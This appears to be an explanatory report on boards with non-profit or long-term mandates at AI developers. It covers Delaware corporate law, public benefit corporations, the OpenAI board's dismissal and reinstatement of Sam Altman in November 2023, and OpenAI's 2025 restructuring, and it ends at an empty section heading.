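# Boards with non-profit or long-term mandates at AI developers

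## How a company board works and what shields it from pressure

A company's investors as a whole normally choose its directors, but some developers of advanced AI have given that power to a non-profit, a trust or a small group of founders. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business. At Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a trust elects a majority of them. Both arrangements are meant to let directors put a public mission ahead of short-term returns. The result can be called an insulated board, because investors seeking short-term returns cannot easily replace its members. People disagree about whether insulation changes what a company does, and much of the disagreement depends on ordinary company law.

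### What a board does

A board of directors is the small group with final authority over a company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding charter) assigns a power to someone else. Most directors have other jobs and meet only periodically. They leave daily business to officers, led by the chief executive, whom the board ordinarily appoints and can dismiss. Mergers, new share issues and changes to the charter need the board's approval, and some of these then need a shareholder vote. The law doesn't require a board vote on a product launch, so directors consider one only if the company's own rules or habits call for it.

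Unless the company's rules require more, a majority of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can make a decision. On a board of nine, three directors can therefore make a decision if only five attend.

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interest above their own. According to the summary of case law in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), directors of an ordinary corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. An ordinary board may therefore turn down quick revenue to protect the company's reputation or avoid a lawsuit years later, but it may not permanently give up value to benefit outsiders. Judges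 rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it, so most of the pressure on a board comes from shareholders.

### How shareholders discipline a board

Shareholders elect the directors, usually every year and with one vote per share. Between elections, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director with or without cause. Directors cannot remove one another, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. In *Klaassen v. Allegro*, a case before the Delaware judge Laster (2013), the board of Allegro Development had dismissed its chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, who owned nearly all the common stock and with it a majority of the votes. He claimed to have removed two directors by written consent and filled their seats himself. A board can dismiss a chief executive who controls the votes, but its members may soon lose their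 own seats.

When a company does badly, its share price falls, and a buyer can acquire a majority of the shares, install new directors and profit from running the business better. The possibility of such a takeover is enough to put pressure on directors. If they decide to sell control of an ordinary company, Delaware's *Revlon* doctrine, from a 1986 case, requires them to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, and courts examine the sale process more closely than usual.

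Rules that protect directors from losing their seats do not reduce a company's need for money, so investors and lenders can get their way without winning a vote. In early 2025 MPower Financing, a student lender, was running short of cash and close to breaching the terms of its debt. Two existing lenders offered money on terms that would raise their combined holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors looked for other offers, then accepted theirs. AI developers need far more capital. Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit accountability at Tufts University, cites the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024, which would have become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit form.

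### Staggered boards, special shares and controlled companies

On a staggered board, only some of the seats, usually a third, are up for election each year, so a hostile buyer who wins every available seat still needs two annual meetings to gain a majority. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can also remove a staggered board's directors only for cause, which in practice means serious misconduct or neglect. A company without a staggered board cannot claim this protection. When shareholders tried to remove VAALCO's directors, the board, which was not staggered, replied that the charter allowed removal only for cause. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016) describes how the court struck that provision down.

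Special share classes are a stronger device. A Delaware charter can give the holders of one class the right to elect some or all of the directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. A holder with almost no economic stake can therefore elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's trust works this way, through what the company calls Class T shares. Founders more often use shares with extra votes. At SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed the AI developer xAI, Elon Musk and other insiders hold shares with ten times the voting power of ordinary ones, according to Whitehead in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*.

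Extra votes often give a company a further exemption once it lists on a stock exchange. In a notice on Nasdaq's rules, the SEC (2009), the US securities regulator, defined a controlled company as one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power. Listed companies normally need a majority of independent directors, but controlled companies are exempt. They must still hold board sessions without management present, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's guide to the listing rules. This control shields a board from pressure from public investors but leaves it fully exposed to pressure from the controller.

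### Non-profits and their regulators

A non-profit corporation has no shareholders, so nobody can buy control of it. Its directors often choose their own successors. They must use its assets for its charitable purpose and cannot take a share of its earnings. A non-profit can own a for-profit company, however, and the non-profit's directors then cast the owner's votes.

The state attorney general is responsible for enforcement. According to *Charities Regulation 101*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), most attorneys general can pursue directors who breach their duties, seek to dissolve the organisation, and reach settlements that require changes, regular reports or outside monitoring. They also review sales of charitable assets to for-profit buyers, typically when a hospital changes hands. Under *N.Y. Not-for-Profit Corporation Law Section 112*, New York's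 attorney general can ask a court to remove a director for cause. Open Casebook's *Non-Profit Corporations, Charities, and Foundations* notes that often no other body is responsible for a non-profit. These powers address breaches of duty and misuse of assets, so there may be nobody above a non-profit board to object when it makes a lawful but foolish decision.

### The public benefit corporation

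A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose shareholders elect the board in the usual way, unless its charter provides otherwise. Unlike directors of an ordinary corporation, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. The statute does not specify how much weight each should receive.

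The remedy for a board that neglects the balance is weak, for several reasons:

- The directors owe no duty under these provisions to the intended beneficiaries. A person whom the company injures may have an ordinary claim against it, but cannot sue the directors for balancing badly.
- Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. For an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% comes to $10 billion, so a stock-market listing makes such a suit available to far more people.
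- A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".
- The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication.

The first Delaware ruling on these duties came on 29 July 2026 in *Drakes Landing*, which concerned MPower, then a PBC. Shareholders sued the committee that had accepted the lenders' terms. The court held that directors of a PBC have no *Revlon* duty to seek the highest price to the exclusion of other interests, and it dismissed the case. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the statutory protection applied because the plaintiffs had attacked the committee's search for better offers but had not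 challenged its balancing as a whole. Greco and Guarnera add that the court left open whether a closer form of review might apply to sales of control in a PBC.

The plaintiffs complained that the directors had done too little for shareholders. The opposite complaint, that a board gave too little weight to the public benefit, remains untested, and the shareholders entitled to bring it would often be suing to lower their own returns. This corporate form allows directors to favour a mission but puts very little pressure on them to do so.

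### Three meanings of independence

Companies and their critics use "independent" of directors in at least three senses, and a person can easily meet one and fail another.

Stock exchanges' independence rules focus on directors' ties to management. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, a director counts as independent only if the board determines that he or she has no material relationship with the company. The rules exclude anyone who, in the past three years, worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve-month period, not counting directors' fees. Owning even a large number of shares does not disqualify a director. The exchange's explanation, quoted by Weil, is that "the concern is independence from management".

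Independence from financial interest is closer to Delaware law's concept of a "disinterested" director, who is not a party to a transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. The test applies to one transaction at a time, and nomination by an interested party does not by itself count against a director. For listed companies, the Delaware Code now links the two senses of independence, since a director whom the board has found independent under exchange rules is strongly presumed to be disinterested as well. Some AI developers have adopted a stricter standard for certain roles, which must be filled by people with no stake in the company at all.

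A director has independence from removal when no one who dislikes their decisions can easily remove them from the board. Stock exchanges do not test for this kind of independence. The following cases are invented, but each is of a common type.

| Director | Independent of management | Free of financial interest | Secure from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired judge with no shares, in a company with a majority shareholder | Yes | Yes | No |
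| Partner in an investment fund that owns 15% of the company | Usually | No, where the fund's interests are at stake | No |
| Founder and chief executive with most of the votes | No | No | Yes |
| Unpaid director of a non-profit whose board fills its own vacancies | Yes | Yes | Largely |

An insulated board, strictly speaking, needs only security from removal. Its supporters usually want the other two as well, and founder control supplies neither.

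### The case for insulation

Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, but the damage a company does to others has no such limit. In an invented example, a company worth $500 billion considers a release with a 99% chance of adding $10 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $2 trillion in all and bankrupts the company. The shareholders' expected gain is $9.9 billion and their expected loss is $5 billion, so the release is worth about $4.9 billion to them, and a board that serves them faithfully would approve it. Counting all the damage, the expected loss is $20 billion, so the release leaves the world about $10 billion worse off on average.

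In most dangerous industries, liability, licensing and inspection narrow that gap. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, report that the founders believe AI companies do not yet face the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies. On this view, a board with a public mandate substitutes for the missing laws.

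Competition makes the problem worse. Several developers might all prefer that everyone test for longer, but any one that waits alone loses customers, staff and funding, and its investors can vote in directors who will hurry. An insulated board can delay a release before its rivals do. Rivals also have more reason to trust its promise to keep to a joint slowdown, because shareholders cannot remove the directors for keeping that promise.

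Outside investors see what safety work costs this year but can hardly judge its quality, so a board that fears a fall in the share price has reason to cut spending that shows no visible results. Whitehead, a critic of founder control, accepts that the complaint about short-term market pressure has some merit. She also notes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper. Ordinary shareholder oversight is a poor guarantee against disaster, and an alternative could improve on it without being perfect.

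### The case against insulation

Elections and takeovers are also how companies correct mistakes. Directors whom nobody can remove keep their seats even if they govern badly, and a mandate such as the benefit of humanity makes it hard to tell how well they governed. Profit is a crude measure of performance, but it is one that outsiders can check. A board that must balance several interests can defend almost any decision by pointing to an interest it served. Ebrahim notes that a PBC's board itself decides how to weigh those interests.

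Insulating a board from shareholders may also shield executives from oversight. Executives control most of what directors learn about the company, and they often have a say in who joins the board. If the directors are deferential, removing the threat from shareholders removes the last check on the chief executive. Overlapping boards make oversight harder still. When Ebrahim wrote about OpenAI, all but one member of the foundation's and the company's boards served on both, and he asks how directors could oversee themselves. Whitehead fears that, across the leading developers, protection of the public now depends on the good intentions of a few founders.

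Competition can also weaken the case for caution, because one cautious board does not slow its rivals, and if its company falls behind, less careful developers may lead the field. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Directors who accept this have a reason to keep racing that comes from the mission itself, so protecting them from shareholders will not remove it. The public also has no say in choosing these directors. Whitehead argues that governments should design rules with these corporate structures in mind, since individual judgement is a poor last line of defence.

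Most designs compromise by letting someone change or abolish the insulated body's powers without its consent. Institutional investors have lobbied for time limits on shares with extra votes. At Anthropic, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can alter the trust without the trustees' agreement. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe, while Whitehead takes it as a sign that the founders and their main backers hold ultimate authority. Both descriptions fit the clause. Which matters more depends on whether investors are more likely to wrongly remove a careful board or to be stuck with a careless one. This is partly an empirical question, and the clearest measurements come from ordinary companies, such as those on which Massachusetts imposed staggered boards in 1990.

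### Five questions for any insulated board

A charter may give directors a noble purpose and leave them without the means to act on it. Five questions help to find out what a board can really do:

1. Who appoints and removes its members? The holder of the power to remove usually matters most, because a director who owes a seat to one group and can lose it to another will watch the second.
2. What is its mandate? It may permit directors to put safety first, or require it, and somebody may or may not have standing to enforce it.
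3. Which decisions reach it? Hiring a chief executive and selling the company do so by law or custom. Training a new model, releasing it or weakening a safety policy may never come to a vote.
4. What does it know? Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a board without staff, experts or a right to documents may see only what management chooses to show it.
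5. Who can override it? The charter and any trust agreement give the formal answer, but employees who threaten to leave and investors who withhold money can have the same effect. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within days.

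## OpenAI in November 2023: a non-profit board removes its chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Late the following Tuesday it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Investors had no vote on either decision. Several of the people involved have since described the episode under oath in a lawsuit.

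### A non-profit over a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and they set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the non-profit's control. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company, because investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their stake. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

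The company's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork. A later operating agreement, quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, notes that the operating agreement made this duty contractual. The duty was stricter than the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors.

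To limit conflicts of interest, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

Microsoft was by far the largest investor. It put in $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. It received a minority economic interest but no board seat. The board could decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, and Microsoft's existing licences would then end. This structure lasted until October 2025, when the company became a public benefit corporation (PBC), according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

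On paper, then, investors could not dismiss, outvote or buy out the directors. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist investors. But she added that the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

### Who sat on the board

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, a venture investor; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Nobody replaced them. Of the six who remained, three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and chairman), and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three were McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's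 Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2023) described these three as independent and said that they held no equity.

The departures made the dismissal possible, because four votes are a majority of six directors but not of nine. In his October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever agreed that he had been waiting until a majority of directors was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removing Altman had not seemed feasible before the departures.

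The board was well protected from investors but much less so from its own members. Unlike directors of an ordinary Delaware company, those of OpenAI's non-profit could remove one another, including the independent directors. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported asking her to leave.

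### From the dismissal to the return

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document from the trial exhibits. The board announced the decision the next day, saying that after a "deliberative review process" it had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. It gave no examples.

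Brockman lost his board seat but was to stay on as president. He resigned that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. Microsoft at first accepted the change. It told the Associated Press in a statement that it remained committed to "Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

McCauley testified that on Saturday 18 November the directors were hearing reports of phone calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees there had been "an evil coup". According to Sutskever, at some point after the dismissal executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent.

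The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that this happened on the Saturday or Sunday. He remembered a call with Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said that the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner publicly disputed this in a reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, writing that she had not arranged the call and that he was wrong about the others' support. OpenAI's Charter allowed for joining a like-minded organisation to avoid a race.

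Negotiations over Altman's return failed on Sunday 19 November. D'Angelo was looking for a board line-up that all sides could accept, but Altman texted Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo that his proposal did not work. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 messages in 14 hours. Murati reported that the directors were set on their decision and had explained their reasons to her. They wanted a new chief executive in place that night and chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. In a new statement, the board still gave no details but stood by the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

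On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new group, and offered to hire any OpenAI employee who followed them. OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. According to Field, more than 750 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman. That morning, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were close to getting the board to resign.

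**Tuesday 21 November.** Late in the evening, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of D'Angelo; Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, which was a concession to the outgoing directors.

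### What came out later

As part of the settlement, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct an outside review, which Taylor and Summers oversaw. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but no full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, and found that the directors had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to answer. Sutskever said that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor and Summers's independence, but felt too far removed from the review to judge it.

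Just before the summary appeared, Isaac (2024), a *New York Times* reporter, revealed that Murati had taken concerns about Altman to the board in the weeks before his dismissal. She had publicly supported his return, and the employees who signed the letter below her probably did not know she had raised concerns.

Far more emerged in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026, and in May the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Altman's removal was a side issue, and the court did not have to rule on it. Musk's lawyers wanted testimony that damaged Altman, while some witnesses still owned OpenAI shares worth billions of dollars.

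The main exhibit on the dismissal was a 52-page memo that Sutskever had sent to the three independent directors in 2023. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever testified that the independent directors had asked for the memo and that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He also testified that he had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman because he expected that if Altman learned of the discussions about his conduct, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

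Accounts differ on how long Sutskever spent on this. Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*, citing Reuters, reports that he told the court he had collected evidence for nearly a year. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* says he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, which is closer to what he said in his deposition.

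Murati confirmed much of the complaint. She testified that her concern was that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she also blamed the directors, whose handling of the dismissal had caused "complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *'My concern with Sam was…'*. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, report that Altman disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. When Musk's lawyer questioned him about the former directors' accusations, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

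### Was safety a reason?

WilmerHale found that the board's decision to remove Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances, and neither Murati nor Toner described a model so dangerous that the board had to act. Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". Toner testified that the cause was a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single thing.

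The former directors nevertheless connect their loss of trust in Altman with safety. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that he had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they were really overseeing the company when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

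The most concrete safety allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts Murati's testimony that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review, and that she did not believe him. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode. But when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had not asked Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. A lie about the review would have been serious even if the model was harmless, but the directors seem to have acted on Murati's account alone.

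The reviews were still informal. In her deposition, Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026) in *The Verge*.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. WilmerHale examined whether a product hazard had prompted the dismissal, and apparently none had. The directors were worried that they could not rely on Altman to tell them about any hazard. Safety was therefore probably an indirect reason for the dismissal. The episode is weak evidence that a non-profit board will stop a dangerous release, because the board was not deciding on a release when it dismissed him.

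### Why the decision did not hold

Employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had recruited them partly by offering a share of future profits, and in November 2023 many were waiting to sell some of their holdings to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a company valuation of about $86 billion. If OpenAI had collapsed, the sale would have ended too. The non-profit structure capped these stakes but did not remove them, so staff still had a lot to lose from a decision the board made for the sake of the mission.

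It is hard to establish how much this financial interest mattered. Almost everyone signed the letter, presumably including recent hires with little to sell. Employees also had reason to fear for their jobs and projects, many admired Altman, and the public campaign of hearts and slogans made it easy to see who had stayed silent. Sutskever, who had a large stake, denied that he had worried about losing it and said he signed because the company would otherwise be destroyed. His lawyer would not let him say what the stake was worth in 2023. By May 2026 it was worth about $7 billion, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026), but OpenAI's valuation had risen about tenfold since 2023.

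Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable because it could hire them all at once. Without its job offer, hundreds of people would have had to find new employers separately, and many might have stayed. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had the right to use its technology in Microsoft products, as Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* explains, so the employees could have continued much of their work there. Other companies were recruiting too, and Search Engine Journal noted an offer from Salesforce to OpenAI's researchers at the time.

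Even so, Microsoft does not seem to have pushed for a reversal from the start. It endorsed Murati on the Friday, and she sent most of the messages between her and Nadella that weekend. She told Altman that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this", and she asked Nadella to show public support for the staff. Nadella testified that he had been "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse". Microsoft, a large investor with no vote, had great influence because the employees were already in revolt, and it might have had much less if they had been calm.

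The board's silence made the revolt worse. Nadella said that the phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company so deeply involved with OpenAI, and that he never received a clear explanation. Staff also had to guess at the reasons. The directors may have kept quiet because they feared lawsuits, and a full account would also have exposed Murati as a source. Toner complained in her testimony that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision.

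A fuller explanation might have won over some of the staff and made Microsoft slower to take sides, but it probably would not have saved the decision. The two executives who knew the case best were Murati, who had supplied the evidence, and Sutskever, who had written it up. Both still signed the letter because they decided that losing the company was worse.

The available evidence suggests that poor preparation did more damage. The directors gave the interim job to Murati without making sure that she would defend their decision. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its action. Toner said she "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realize that her own support would give the board that legitimacy. Murati was working to reverse the decision by the time Altman asked her, in one of the text messages, whether D'Angelo knew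 that she had rehired him. She replied that he did.

The directors also did not foresee the employees' reaction. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, which is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the first announcement. Secrecy explains part of this, because if the directors had consulted staff, briefed Microsoft and interviewed witnesses, Altman would probably have found out and could have organised against them earlier. But they could still have quietly found a successor who wanted the job and prepared a statement with at least one checkable example.

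The case for dismissal also had gaps. Sutskever's memo named people whom the directors might want to question, but he was not aware of any follow-up, and he had not spoken to most of them. He repeated a claim about Altman's departure from the start-up investor Y Combinator that he had heard from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. He has since concluded that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

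David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was more willing to side with the directors. He testified that a non-profit board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion assumed that Musk's side could prove the facts. His opinion is consistent with WilmerHale's view that the board had the discretion to act. Employees had not seen the board's evidence, so gaps in it cannot have caused their revolt. The gaps mattered more to the directors, who had little verified material to publish when everyone demanded an explanation.

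These causes worked together and cannot be ranked precisely from the record. The threat of a mass departure came closest to being sufficient on its own, since it would have left the directors in charge of very little. Microsoft's offer made that threat practical to carry out. Better preparation and a fuller explanation were the two things within the directors' control that might have kept enough people from joining it.

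### The power to dismiss and the power to make it last

The board's legal power worked as designed. Four directors removed Altman, a celebrated chief executive, in a day, and neither he nor Microsoft could outvote them. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors were a majority of the four who remained, so they could have kept Altman out for as long as they were willing to accept the consequences.

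For the decision to last, the directors needed a new chief executive to stay, researchers to keep working, and a supplier to keep providing computing power. None of them owed the directors anything. The investors' agreements gave the mission priority over returns, but they could not make anyone keep working. Because OpenAI depended on scarce staff and outside computing, these groups could override the board, although the company's governing documents gave them no such power.

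The board could have let the company fail. Directors of a non-profit that exists to make AI safe might in principle prefer no company to a badly led one, which seems to be the thought behind Toner's remark to the executives. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but said that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no. Letting the company fail also had a practical problem, because the staff would have gone on building similar systems at Microsoft, an ordinary listed company where the non-profit's board had no authority.

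Those who had challenged Altman mostly lost their influence. Murati testified that after his return he kept putting off important decisions and telling people what he thought they wanted to hear. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, told the court she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

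## OpenAI since 2024: a foundation that appoints the company's board

Thirteen months after Sam Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to change the plan, and in October 2025 it completed a different restructuring, the recapitalization. The non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, but since the 2026 appointments, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors have also sat on the company's board, so most of them oversee a board they belong to.

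### How the non-profit kept control

Under the plan of December 2024, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the non-profit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The non-profit would have kept some shares, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that these would have given it no more say than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI had not committed the new company to the non-profit's mission. It had a strong financial reason to convert, because the money it raised in late 2024 would otherwise turn into debt.

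The non-profit's board still controlled OpenAI, so the plan needed its agreement. Protection from investors does not stop directors from giving up control themselves, and the resistance to the plan came from outside.

Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's possible conversion. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a non-profit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, supervises charities with assets in his state and ran his own investigation. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 non-profit, labour and philanthropic groups, lobbied California to intervene, and Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI.

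On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. Ten days later, in a letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) rejected a petition against its plans and maintained that it was complying fully with its legal obligations.

Both sides agree that the attorneys general influenced OpenAI's plan. OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), wrote that the company had made several changes because of its discussions with the attorneys general and was better for them.

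Neither official formally approved the result. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. In return OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions, which it and the California Attorney General (2025) set out in a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, the day before OpenAI announced the deal was complete. Delaware's conditions are nearly the same.

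| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit's control | Over the whole business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and has approval rights on safety and security |
| Mission comes before profit | On every decision | On no decision | On safety and security decisions |
| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, plus a warrant |
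| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | None mentioned | No |

The last row shows a protection that the settlement did not restore. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the non-profit could in principle have kept an AGI system off the market. Not For Private Gain notes that this exclusion no longer exists. The Foundation's influence over AGI now depends on its ordinary powers over directors and safety.

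### What the non-profit gained and gave up

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. That implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The Foundation gets these shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. The further the price exceeds that target, the more shares it gets. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but does not give a number of shares.

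In exchange, the non-profit gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of those caps, so this example uses an invented total of $1 trillion for investors and staff. If OpenAI eventually produced $10 trillion for its owners, the non-profit would have received about $9 trillion under the old rules. Its 26% stake would bring $2.6 trillion, before counting the warrant. If OpenAI produced only $500 billion, the non-profit would have received about $10 billion under the old rules and would receive $130 billion under the new ones. With these numbers, the old structure would give the non-profit more once the total passed about $1.3 trillion. The non-profit therefore gains if OpenAI does moderately well, and may lose a great deal if OpenAI becomes as dominant as the caps were designed for.

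Critics object that the public has no independent valuation to judge this exchange by. Not For Private Gain argues that outsiders cannot fully assess it without the terms of the warrant and the old caps. OpenAI answers that independent financial advisers assisted the non-profit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Jennings also hired her own adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, but her announcement gave no valuation. Bonta's promise not to object relied on information from OpenAI and on the premise that the deal was financially fair to the non-profit. The beneficiaries therefore cannot check the expert advice that informed the decision.

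### OpenAI's Class N shares

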